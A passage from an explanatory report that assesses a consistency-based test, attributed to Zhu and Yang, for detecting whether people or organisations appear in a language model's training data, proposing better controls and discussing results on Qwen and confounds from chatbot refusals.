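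Better controls would separate the two explanations. The most useful control would be real organisations founded after the dataset was complete, with clues from their own web pages. The prompts would make sense, but the model could not have learned about the organisations. If the test still flagged most of them, it would be measuring the coherence of the prompts. A tester could also give real names unrelated clues, or give a spliced name all the clues from a single page. Zhu and Yang tried none of these, so we can't tell how much of the 83.8% would remain with better controls.

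The trust could run a small version of the first control itself by writing plausible clues for an invented charity and using the same prompts for both names. If the chatbot describes both charities equally consistently, the test provides no evidence about what was in the training data.

The trial on Qwen is also the only one on a large model, and it covered only people, not organisations, which were the harder category on the smaller model. The best balanced accuracy was 88.3%, and the best detection rate at 1% false positives was 49.5%. Alibaba has not published Qwen's corpus, so the researchers had to assume that the real people were in it, which is reasonable for people with Wikipedia pages.

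Refusals by current chatbots could distort the results of this test, as they can with semantic entropy. If a chatbot replied to all 14 prompts that it had no reliable information about the trust, a classifier trained on an older model could label the trust as part of the corpus because the replies were consistent.
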